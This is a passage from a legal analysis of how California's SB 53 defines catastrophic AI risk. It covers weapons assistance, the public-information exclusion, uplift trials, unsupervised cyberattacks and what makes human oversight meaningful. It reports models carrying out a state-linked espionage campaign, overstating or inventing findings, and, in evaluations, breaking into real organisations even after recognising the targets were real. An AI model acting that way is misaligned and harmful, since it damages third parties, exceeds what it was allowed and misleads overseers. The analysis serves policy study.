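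Those provisions together come close to a marginal-risk test for weapons, but not for crimes that a model commits by itself. If an unsupervised agent stole $1.2 billion from a bank, it would have contributed materially to the loss even if a human gang with ordinary software could have stolen the same amount. The statutory test is what the model does, although the developer could cite the expert group's advice and argue that the agent added nothing to the existing danger. The comparison with existing tools hardly arises for evading control, since tools such as search engines do not evade control.

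The remaining difficulty is whether to compare a model with older technology or with other AI models. If other models count, the company that published open weights has a good argument that its model did not materially contribute, because the stranger could have used another one. But then five companies could each release a model capable of guiding a chemical attack, and each could conclude that its own release added no risk because the other four models were available.

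Comparing a model with older technology avoids that result and fits the expert group's example of search engines. It also fits the public-information exclusion, under which another foundation model does not count as an alternative source. A developer could reply that because legislators ruled out comparisons with other models only in that exclusion, they must have meant to allow them in the main clause. Comparing with older technology is still the better reading, because the developer's reading would let companies leave a danger unassessed on the grounds that several of them had created it.

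### Harm caused in combination with other software

The definition's last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Almost every AI agent combines a model with other software. A typical hacking agent might consist of a model, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer, a scanner that finds vulnerable machines and a tool that guesses passwords.

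Suppose such an agent shuts down a hospital network and more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury. If the model chose the target, interpreted the scanner's results and decided which flaw to exploit, it contributed materially and the exclusion would not apply, even though criminals had used the scanner and the password tool for years. The exclusion would apply if an ordinary computer worm did all the damage and the model only translated the worm's menus into another language.

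The second case, in which the model only translates menus, would fail the definition even without the exclusion. The main clause already requires a material contribution, and the model is not carrying out a cyberattack. The exclusion differs only in requiring the contribution to come from the model itself, rather than from the developer's handling of it. Suppose a company sells its model in a package with a powerful scanner, and criminals use only the scanner. The company's deployment might be said to contribute to the harm although the model did not, and the exclusion would then rule the case out. But the listed-conduct requirement would normally rule it out first, because the model did nothing.

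The exclusion is nearly redundant because of its history. SB 1047 covered copies of a model combined with other software, so its drafters needed to exclude programs in which the model played no important part. Their exclusion depended on whether the model had materially contributed to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable the harm. This differs from contributing to the harm itself, because a model can make malware more capable without taking part in the attack. SB 53 dropped the quoted words, so its exclusion now repeats the test in the main clause.

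Courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and this exclusion can still be useful. It clarifies that a model does not contribute to a harm merely by being part of a larger program. It also implies that harm from a model combined with other tools counts when the model contributes materially, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by blaming the other tools.

### The dispute over open-ended terms

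The business groups that wrote to the Assembly committee also complained of "inherently subjective" language in the provision protecting whistleblowers who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The same objection applies to "material". Two careful companies could disagree about whether a 2 in 10,000 chance is material, and neither would know in advance which view the Attorney General would take.

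Other critics were less troubled. *More on SB 53* calls SB 1047's rules on how companies develop models vague and impossible to comply with, and SB 53 less onerous because it has no such rules. Vague terms do less damage in a law that mainly requires companies to explain themselves than in one that makes them liable for harm. The act also protects a developer's statements about catastrophic risk if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest misjudgment about materiality should not make a published statement unlawful.

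There is also a practical case for not setting a numerical probability threshold. Nobody can reliably distinguish a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000 from one of 3 in 10,000 for an attack that has never happened, and a company required to stay below a fixed probability could choose assumptions that kept its estimate under the limit. Trials that measure how much a model helps people with tasks needed for such an attack may give better evidence. Large frontier developers must also publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders can compare.

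The greater danger of open terms may be that they let companies do too little. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a policy can fail when each company alone decides whether it is covered, and pointed to widespread "null compliance" with an earlier AI policy in New York. They were discussing which companies a law should cover, but judgments about materiality have the same weakness. A developer that privately decides a risk is immaterial may never publish an assessment of it, so outsiders would not know there was a decision to challenge.

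## Help with weapons, and the exclusion for publicly accessible information

The first conduct the definition lists is a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The definition later excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere. A developer has to read the two provisions together, because most of the help a chatbot can give with a weapon is information.

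### Who can receive the help

The weapons clause applies even if a human supervises the model throughout, whereas a cyberattack or a theft counts only if nobody meaningfully supervises it. A chemist could plan an attack, check every answer the model gave and do all the physical work, and the model would still have provided assistance.

The clause covers help given to anyone, whether a beginner, a trained biologist, an organised group or a foreign government. However, the definition excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, so it would not cover the risk created if a national laboratory lawfully used a frontier model to design a nuclear warhead.

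"Assistance" fits less well if no human is involved, such as when a model makes and releases a poison through automated equipment that nobody is directing. This probably makes no difference, because the definition separately covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder if a human did it, which would include a mass poisoning.

### What makes help "expert-level"

The twelve definitions in AGORA's copy of the act don't cover "expert-level", "creation", "release" or any of the four types of weapon. "Expert-level" could mean that a specialist would normally have to provide the help, or that the help lets the user perform like a specialist.

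The two readings give different results when a model answers a hard question perfectly but the user cannot follow the answer. That help is expert-level in quality but not in effect. The quality reading is better because "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person receiving it. The user's limitations still matter to whether the model would materially contribute to the harm.

On the quality reading, the clause does not cover some useful help. For example, a model might teach a beginner laboratory skills that any junior technician has. Those lessons could be what the beginner most needs, but they would not be expert-level on their own. If the model also solved the specialist problems, it would make more sense to judge its help as a whole, as one would judge the help of a human adviser who had spent months on a project.

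The act also doesn't say which experts set the standard. A doctoral student in microbiology and a veteran of a state weapons programme are both experts compared with the general public. If the standard is practising researchers, models have already met it on at least one test. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 benchmark, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting practical laboratory problems. If the standard is weapons specialists, outsiders would struggle to check whether a model meets it, because few such specialists can discuss their work. Under either standard, a wrong answer does not count as expert-level assistance, even if the model gives it confidently.

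SB 1047 had no such requirement. The weapons provision in the California Legislature's final text covered "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon resulting in mass casualties, if the model caused or materially enabled the harm. Basic help could have qualified if the attack depended on it.

### Creation, release and the missing weapons

Assistance "in the creation" of a weapon should cover final assembly and the steps before it, such as choosing an approach, obtaining materials and fixing failed attempts. Advice on when and where to use a finished weapon is assistance in its release. Help with stealing a finished weapon or smuggling it across a border is harder to classify. A prosecutor would call it assistance in the later release, while a developer would reply that theft and transport are separate activities that the Legislature could have named.

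"Release" is an odd word for detonating a nuclear weapon. A court would probably treat detonation as release, because it would make little sense for the law to cover help with building a nuclear weapon but not with setting one off. The equivalent word in SB 1047 was "use", which covers detonation.

SB 53 also leaves unclear when a dangerous substance becomes a weapon. Section 11417 of California's Penal Code defines weapons of mass destruction to include industrial agents intentionally released as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, likewise treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. SB 53 refers to neither, but both suggest that intent matters more than how the substance was made. Under that approach, an attacker who opens the valves of an industrial tank has released a chemical weapon, but a vaccine laboratory that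 accidentally lets a virus escape has not released a biological one, even if a model helped its staff grow the virus.

The weapons clause does not cover conventional explosives, firearms, fires or armed drones. The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times the act's casualty threshold, yet the clause would not apply if a frontier model gave someone expert help with a similar bomb. A bomb that spreads radioactive material would count as a radiological weapon, so whether the clause applies depends on what the explosion disperses, not on how many people it could kill.

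### The four conditions of the exclusion

The exclusion covers a risk from information that a frontier model outputs, if the public can also get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion has four conditions, and a developer relying on it would probably have to show that the risk meets all four, since courts usually place that burden on the party claiming an exception.

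**The exclusion covers only risk from information that the model outputs.** It does not cover risk from an agent's actions, such as ordering supplies or operating laboratory equipment, even if a public manual describes each action. If a model gives a user both a textbook page and weeks of individual coaching, the exclusion removes only the risk from the page.

**The information must be publicly accessible some other way.** Information in a library book qualifies, and information in a journal article that anyone can buy most likely does too, but a company's confidential files do not qualify. The act does not require the public source to be lawful, so a secret document leaked onto an open website also seems to qualify. The act also does not specify when the information must be accessible, so a developer that relies on a web page should check that the page is still there.

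**The public version must be in a substantially similar form.** This condition concerns how the information is presented as well as the underlying facts. Clear instructions and raw measurements may contain the same facts, but few people could use the measurements as they would the instructions. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the condition as "substantially the same form", which is slightly stricter than the enacted wording.

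**The other source must not be a foundation model.** The act's definition of a foundation model has no minimum size, so even a chatbot far below the 10^26 threshold does not count as an alternative source. A specialised program might count. Software that only predicts the properties of molecules, and was trained only on data about them, is probably not a foundation model, so information that anyone can get from it could be publicly accessible.

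### How the wording developed

Both the exclusion and its difficulties go back to SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explained that the bill's early "significantly more difficult" test excluded too many harms. For example, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors told the committee that they had only meant to exclude information people could easily find elsewhere, such as online.

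The committee therefore proposed an exclusion limited to information, but it identified two problems with its own wording. AI models would in effect gain some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. The wording also did not address online information that had come from another advanced AI. The final version of SB 1047 and later SB 53 addressed the second problem in different ways.

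| Version | What it excluded | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before the June 2024 amendments | Harms not "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model | Could excuse a model's physical actions as well as its information |
| SB 1047 as proposed in June 2024 | Harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Text written by another AI could count as public |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model | Specialist information stayed within the bill, but smaller AI models could count as sources |
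| SB 53 as enacted | Risks from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model | Specialist sources can count, but no foundation model can |

SB 53's exclusion is wider than SB 1047's because it no longer refers to an "ordinary person". A commenter replying to *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a developer could have been liable under SB 1047 for repeating public information if an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained it. An example is an obscure conference paper that only a specialist would know to look for. Under SB 53, the paper is publicly accessible if members of the public can obtain it, however unlikely they are to find it.

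There is a reasonable case for the change, because a developer can check whether a document is public more easily than it can guess what an ordinary person could find. But finding and recognising the right document can be much of the work, and a model that does this for a beginner may add considerable risk. SB 53 has to address that risk through the words "substantially similar form", which SB 1047 did not contain.

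### Four test cases

The exclusion applies most clearly when a model reproduces a passage from a chemistry textbook. The passage is information, the public can read it in the book, the form is identical and a human wrote it. The exclusion should still apply if the model changes a few words. A translation is a less clear case, but a faithful one keeps the order, detail and level of the original, so it is probably still in a substantially similar form.

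A synthesis of scattered papers is a harder case. Suppose twelve published papers each contain one piece of a method, and a model selects the pieces, resolves their contradictions and writes a single plan. The developer could argue that every fact in the plan is public, but nobody has published the plan itself. The words "in a substantially similar form" would barely limit the exclusion if a dozen fragments counted as finished instructions. The exclusion should not apply unless someone has already published a review that combines the pieces in much the same way.

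The Assembly committee's comparison with a search engine supports this result. The committee contrasted locating information with combining it, and that contrast applies to both known and unknown weapons. A developer could argue that known weapons are different because the committee's example was a "previously unknown pathogen", for which no public instructions could exist. That is a fair point about the example, but it does not affect the broader contrast.

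Tailored troubleshooting is even less likely to fall under the exclusion. A user describes what went wrong, perhaps uploads a photograph, and the model works out the likely cause and what to change. No public source discusses that user's particular failure. If the model gives only the standard advice found in equipment manuals, the exclusion may cover it. Otherwise the developer would have to argue that the user could have asked on a discussion forum, but an answer that nobody has written yet is not publicly accessible information.

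Text available only from another AI model fails the last condition, even if millions of people can use that model for free. It is less clear whether a web page qualifies if a person created it by pasting in a chatbot's answer. On a literal reading it does, because the page is not a foundation model. But the committee identified this problem in 2024, and a literal reading would let a developer's model supply the public source that later excuses the same model. Asking where the information originated is a better test, although developers will often be unable to tell whether a human or a model wrote a page.

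### What evidence could settle the question

Developers test models for weapons risks in three main ways, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026): automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, and human uplift trials. An uplift trial compares how well one group of people does with access to a model and another does without it. Automated tests can help show whether a model's answers are expert-level. An uplift trial comes closer to testing what the exclusion covers, particularly if the group without the model can use the internet but no AI, because that group then has roughly the sources that the exclusion counts.

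*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

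The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. They also switched off the models' safety filters, so the trial measured what the models could add before safeguards. The act's assessment duties suggest that a developer should start there. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 model users (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. Model users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of model users and 55.3% of the others succeeded. Model users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

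After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled the five tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate for model users is about 28%, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible. The data are consistent with models slightly hindering people, having no effect, or more than doubling their chance of success.

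The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. On average, model users got further through the steps of each task, which would matter if people who came close in eight weeks could finish with more time.

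The participants' experience helps to explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that involved analysing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have noticed. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

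### A larger effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. The researchers gave beginners eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets allowed a comparison with experts who had no AI, and the beginners with models did better than the experts on three.

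The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that people were not using the models' full capabilities. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This study was smaller and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written problems, alternating between working with and without the models, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks. A few participants found some of the test questions posted online. More importantly, an attacker also has to do the physical work, so answering a question four times as accurately does not make an attack four times as likely.

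The studies are relevant to different parts of the definition. Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that models can give expert-level help, at least with problems on paper. The laboratory trial is more informative about whether such help would materially contribute to a beginner's success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compared the two results and suggested that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

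### Why a trial answers the legal question only roughly

Neither study directly tests whether information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. In the laboratory trial, models may have given participants information that no public source contained, which the participants then failed to use. The exclusion would not cover that information, even though the effect was small. In the computer-based study, the answers may have been in published papers that beginners with a search engine never found. The exclusion would then cover some of the information that produced the large effect.

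Trials with beginners would have suited SB 1047 better, because a beginner with a search engine is a good stand-in for the "ordinary person" in that bill. SB 53 dropped the reference to such a person, so the fairer comparison is with what a skilled searcher could find.

Researchers could make that comparison by saving what the model told its users and having specialists look for public equivalents without using AI. The logs of prompts and searches that Hong and colleagues collected could support this. Researchers could also give the internet-only group the best public sources at the start. If model users still did better, the advantage would have to come from something other than finding the documents, such as combining or explaining them.

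Zhang and colleagues came close to the second design on one set of problems by giving participants the published paper on which the task was based. They described the results as closer to a test of interpreting a paper, with or without AI, than of searching the literature. But the models did not receive the paper, so the comparison was uneven.

### Later models and more skilled users

The laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, with GPT-5 arriving six weeks after the start and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so it cannot show what later models would add. The researchers warned against using their results to estimate the worst case. They noted that newer tools make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the weaknesses that held participants back. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested the tasks separately, so the trial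 did not measure whether anyone could complete a whole project.

The trial also does not cover trained users, though the weapons clause treats the risk from them the same as the risk from beginners. A biologist from a neighbouring field can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, so a model might help that person more than it helps a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises this possibility, suggesting that AI could help experts work across disciplines. Trained people might instead gain less because they need less help. A developer that tested only beginners would not know which was true of its model.

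There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also compared a model with the internet alone, but its participants again had no laboratory experience. As of December 2026, there was no known randomised laboratory trial of a model released that year.

All of these studies concern biology. They provide little evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which involve different materials, skills and amounts of published information. A developer therefore cannot use a reassuring result about viruses to dismiss the risk from the other weapons in the clause.

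## Cyberattacks and crimes without human supervision

The weapons clause covers help that a model gives to people. The second kind of listed conduct is a cyberattack or one of four crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In AGORA's copy of the act, that phrase comes before both the cyberattack and the crimes, so the clause excludes supervised cyberattacks as well as supervised crimes.

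### What counts as a cyberattack

The act does not define "cyberattack", and the nearest definitions differ in emphasis. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime, among other things, to knowingly access a computer and copy its data without permission. The definition in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, focuses on the attacker's purpose, such as disrupting a computing environment or stealing information.

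Most cases get the same classification under both. An agent that breaks into a bank's network and wipes its records has carried out a cyberattack, while one that tests the bank's defences at the bank's request has not. An agent that corrupts records the bank gave it full access to is harder to classify. It did not break in, but it did what a hostile intruder would do. If it deleted the records by mistake, "attack" would be a strange word, because an attack normally has an aim.

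SB 1047's cyberattack provision covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. SB 53 has no such limit, so an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange or a retailer can qualify if the possible harm is large enough.

### The four crimes and the ones left out

The four crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) also cover some offenses that the definition doesn't name. Robbery includes theft, so the definition doesn't need to list it separately. Most large frauds count as "theft by false pretense", and ransom demands count as extortion. Including assault matters because an unsupervised agent might injure many people without killing anyone.

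The definition's list of crimes omits arson, vandalism, kidnapping and manslaughter. Leaving out arson makes a large difference if a fire destroys $2 billion of property without killing anyone. Deaths would largely be covered anyway, because under California's felony-murder rule someone who kills a person while committing arson is guilty of murder. If an agent with legitimate access to a power station sabotaged it by running the turbines until they broke, it would have stolen nothing and killed nobody, so the damage would count only if a court called the agent's conduct a cyberattack or found that the agent had evaded someone's control.

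Manslaughter may be the most important crime missing from SB 53's list. In 2020, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire, after its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire in northern California. If an unsupervised model had managed the equipment just as carelessly, the deaths would have exceeded the harm threshold, but neither crime is on the list. This omission fits poorly with the law's findings, which mention malfunctions as well as malicious uses.

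SB 1047 would have covered far more crimes. The version the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June 2024 covered any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson and kidnapping. The final version also covered crimes of gross negligence.

| Version | Cyberattacks | Other crimes | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | On critical infrastructure | Any serious or violent felony | The model had to commit the felony autonomously, but cyberattacks had no such condition |
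| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | On critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The model had to commit the crime with "limited" supervision, but cyberattacks had no such condition |
| SB 53 as enacted | On any target, if the model carries out the attack | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | No meaningful supervision, for cyberattacks and crimes alike |

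### The gap for human-directed cyberattacks

The table's last column shows the most important change. A model that gave a hacker precise instructions for attacking a power grid could have met SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Under SB 53, the risk will probably not be catastrophic even if the model gives the hacker expert help at every stage of an attack, because the hacker is supervising.

The weapons clause can cover a model's help even when a person closely directs the model. Suppose two criminals each consult a frontier model throughout their work, one to make a nerve agent and the other to shut down a hospital network, and each attack seriously injures 80 people. The risk of the nerve agent attack can meet the definition, but the risk of the hospital attack probably cannot, even if the model contributed just as much.

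The legislative record does not explain this difference, and parts of it suggest concern about attacks directed by humans too. The Assembly committee warned in its September 2025 analysis that "malicious entities, including state-sponsored actors" could use AI for large-scale attacks. It added that such an attack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malware and find the weaknesses. A model that gives a human attacker those skills creates much of the danger the committee described. Senator Wiener's press release on the California Senate website listed "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents developers would have to report, without mentioning supervision.

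There is still a reasonable case for treating cyberattacks differently from weapons. Few people have a legitimate need for expert help with a nerve agent, but programmers and security staff need help finding software flaws every day. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an August hearing, describes AI as speeding up both attack and defence. If expert-level help with hacking counted, almost every good coding model would fit that part of the definition. But this argument does not require excluding all human-directed attacks. The harm threshold and the material contribution requirement would still exclude most cases, and SB 1047's phrase "precise instructions" shows that drafters had a narrower option.

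The gap is limited. If a model gives a hacker expert help in making a chemical plant release toxic gas, the weapons clause may apply, because the model has helped release a chemical weapon. A developer that assesses a model in advance also has to consider every likely user, including those who would start an attack and leave the model to run it unsupervised. A model that can do nearly all of an attack under supervision can often do the whole attack without it, and that possibility is enough to meet this part of the definition. The gap therefore matters most for models that are excellent at assisting with attacks but too unreliable to carry them out alone.

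### When supervision stops being meaningful

The clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three excludes it. The act does not specify whose supervision counts. In AI policy, "human oversight" often means a responsible person who can prevent harm, which does not describe a criminal directing an attack. On this reading, the clause would cover human-directed cyberattacks, and the act's liberal-interpretation provision lends some support.

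The reading that a hacker's steering of a tool doesn't count as human supervision is still the weaker one. The text requires only that the supervision be human and meaningful, and "intervention" and "supervision" apply as naturally to a hacker steering a tool as to a safety officer watching one. It is harder to determine how much steering counts as meaningful.

The best real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve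 the move from scouting to breaking in and to decide what data to take.

A developer could argue that these approvals were meaningful because the attack would have stopped without them. The opposing argument is that the model sent thousands of requests, at times several a second, which was too fast for anyone to follow. Nobody was supervising it between approvals, and each of those periods could by itself count as unsupervised conduct.

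GTG-1002 probably falls outside the clause because its operators made the decisions that determined who would be harmed and how badly. Whether a person understood what the model was about to do and could have stopped it matters more than the model's share of the work, since a manager can supervise a project while doing almost none of it. The answer would change if the harm came from something the operators had not approved, such as the agent spreading to a network that nobody had chosen.

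Choosing a target is not enough by itself to count as meaningful human oversight. If it were, hardly any attack would be unsupervised, because somebody nearly always gives an agent its first instruction. Approvals that a person clicks through without reading should not count either, because counting them would leave the word "meaningful" with no effect.

The campaign also shows why attackers may keep a person involved. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. As models become more reliable, attackers will have less reason to check, and more of their attacks will meet the condition that no human supervises the model.

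### Crimes without a criminal mind

Murder requires malice, and theft generally requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property. It is unclear whether a language model can have either. The act's test is whether the conduct would be one of the four crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but the text does not specify what that hypothetical human knows or intends, which leaves at least three plausible readings.

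1. **The human has whatever intent the crime requires.** The June 2024 version of SB 1047 took this approach expressly, referring to a human "with the requisite mental state". The test is easy to apply, but it turns accidents into crimes. If an agent set the wrong dose on hospital pumps and killed 60 patients, its conduct would count as murder, because a human who did the same thing on purpose would be a murderer.

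2. **The human believes whatever the model's written reasoning indicates.** An agent that emptied a real bank account while its reasoning described the money as test data would not have committed theft. This avoids the problem with accidents, but confusion becomes an excuse. It also relies on written reasoning, which may not show what actually produced the behaviour.

3. **The human's intent is whatever a jury would infer from the conduct.** If an agent moved money into accounts it controlled, disguised the transfers and blocked attempts to reverse them, a jury would infer an intent to steal. If the same sum disappeared through a rounding error, it would not.

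The third reading seems best. Courts already infer intent from what people do, and the statute uses the word "conduct". This reading also excludes pure accidents without requiring proof of what goes on inside a model. Someone who favoured the first reading could reply that the act's findings expressly mention malfunctions, and that SB 53 dropped "with the requisite mental state" only because the drafters thought the point obvious.

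The puzzle barely affects cyberattacks. The words about a human committing the conduct apply only to the four crimes, so a developer assessing a cyberattack does not need to imagine a human hacker. The only mental element is whatever the word "attack" implies. For intrusions through a computer network, the cyberattack half of the clause will usually be easier to apply than the half about crimes.

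### What simulated attacks show about foreseeability

An unsupervised cyberattack poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it is foreseeable, and tests on simulated networks are now strong evidence that it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours.

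The institute's *Our Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's Cyber Capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10. The institute's *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

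Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so chance could explain the rise from three to six. But attackers do not need a high success rate if they can try many times. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would be less independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders.

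These results make it very hard for a developer to argue that an unsupervised cyberattack by a model of similar ability was unforeseeable. The hearing paper from the two Assembly committees cites the April evaluation and reports that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

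A simulation provides much less evidence about whether the risk is material or how large the harm could be. The institute's networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Control of a simulated company also has no dollar value. To judge whether a model that succeeds in such a test could cause a loss of more than $1 billion, a developer needs evidence about how well the owners of real networks protect them, what those networks control and how quickly the owners could recover.

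### The intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

Real intrusions soon followed the simulated ones. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

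The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a secret hidden on a fictional network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation.

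The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, taking login credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Mythos 5's reasoning had considered that the registry might be real, then concluded that it was not.
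- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

Assuming the models were large enough to be frontier models, all three incidents involved a cyberattack on almost any definition. Mythos 5 deliberately broke into computer systems and was mistaken only about whose they were, although a developer could argue that it attacked nobody because its reasoning treated everything as an exercise. Whether the incidents involved theft is less certain. On the second reading of the mental-state test, the case for theft seems much stronger for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5, because Opus 4.7 had recognised in its reasoning that the company was real.

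People wrote the exercises and started the models, but nobody chose or approved the real targets. The earliest incident occurred in April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. The company acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had kept transcripts throughout, but transcripts that nobody reads for months are not meaningful oversight. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* draws a similar distinction between keeping logs and having controls that work as events happen.

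Testing a model is part of developing it, and running a model is a use of it, so the developer's contribution counts even though giving a model to an outside evaluator is not deployment under the act. The models carried out the break-ins themselves, so their contribution to any harm was material, and none of the exclusions applies.

The known harm was tiny by the act's standards. Anthropic reported no injuries and gave no dollar figure, but nothing in its account suggests losses near $1 billion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incidents.

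The definition of catastrophic risk concerns what could happen, so the actual harm does not settle whether the models posed such a risk. Some of the evidence is worrying. Mythos 5 did not control how many systems would run its package, and the package was removed by the registry's automatic security rather than by the model or its developer. The same behaviour could have done much more damage if the package had reached more important systems.

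Other evidence suggests a smaller risk. The models broke into real organisations in only about 1 in 23,500 of the runs, using basic techniques against weak security. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, which the company said would have blocked the behaviour. This is a reason to expect fewer such attacks when customers use the models, but not during testing, when developers often switch the safeguards off.

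Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether the Hugging Face breach had demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase from the act's reporting rules. They thought this hard to show, because an intrusion with limited financial loss and no injuries is far from mass harm, and because most improvements in AI models make autonomous attacks more dangerous to some degree. Anthropic's incidents are similarly limited as evidence. They leave little doubt that a model can carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, but they do not show how much damage such an attack could do.

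Nearly all of the evidence also comes from the company. Lowenstein Sandler noted that both companies' accounts were largely self-reported and open to revision. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such a review could help answer the question of size if it examined what the models could have reached as well as what they did reach.

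OpenAI's August proposal and the wider incident reporting that Governor Newsom raised in his September order would address incidents like these without requiring proof that mass harm was possible. OpenAI's proposal targets conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Neither idea would cover a released model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack.

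## Models that evade control

The third kind of listed conduct is a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Unlike the clause on cyberattacks and crimes, this one does not require a crime or an absence of human supervision, so a model can meet it while people are watching and trying to stop it. The act does not define "evading" or "control".

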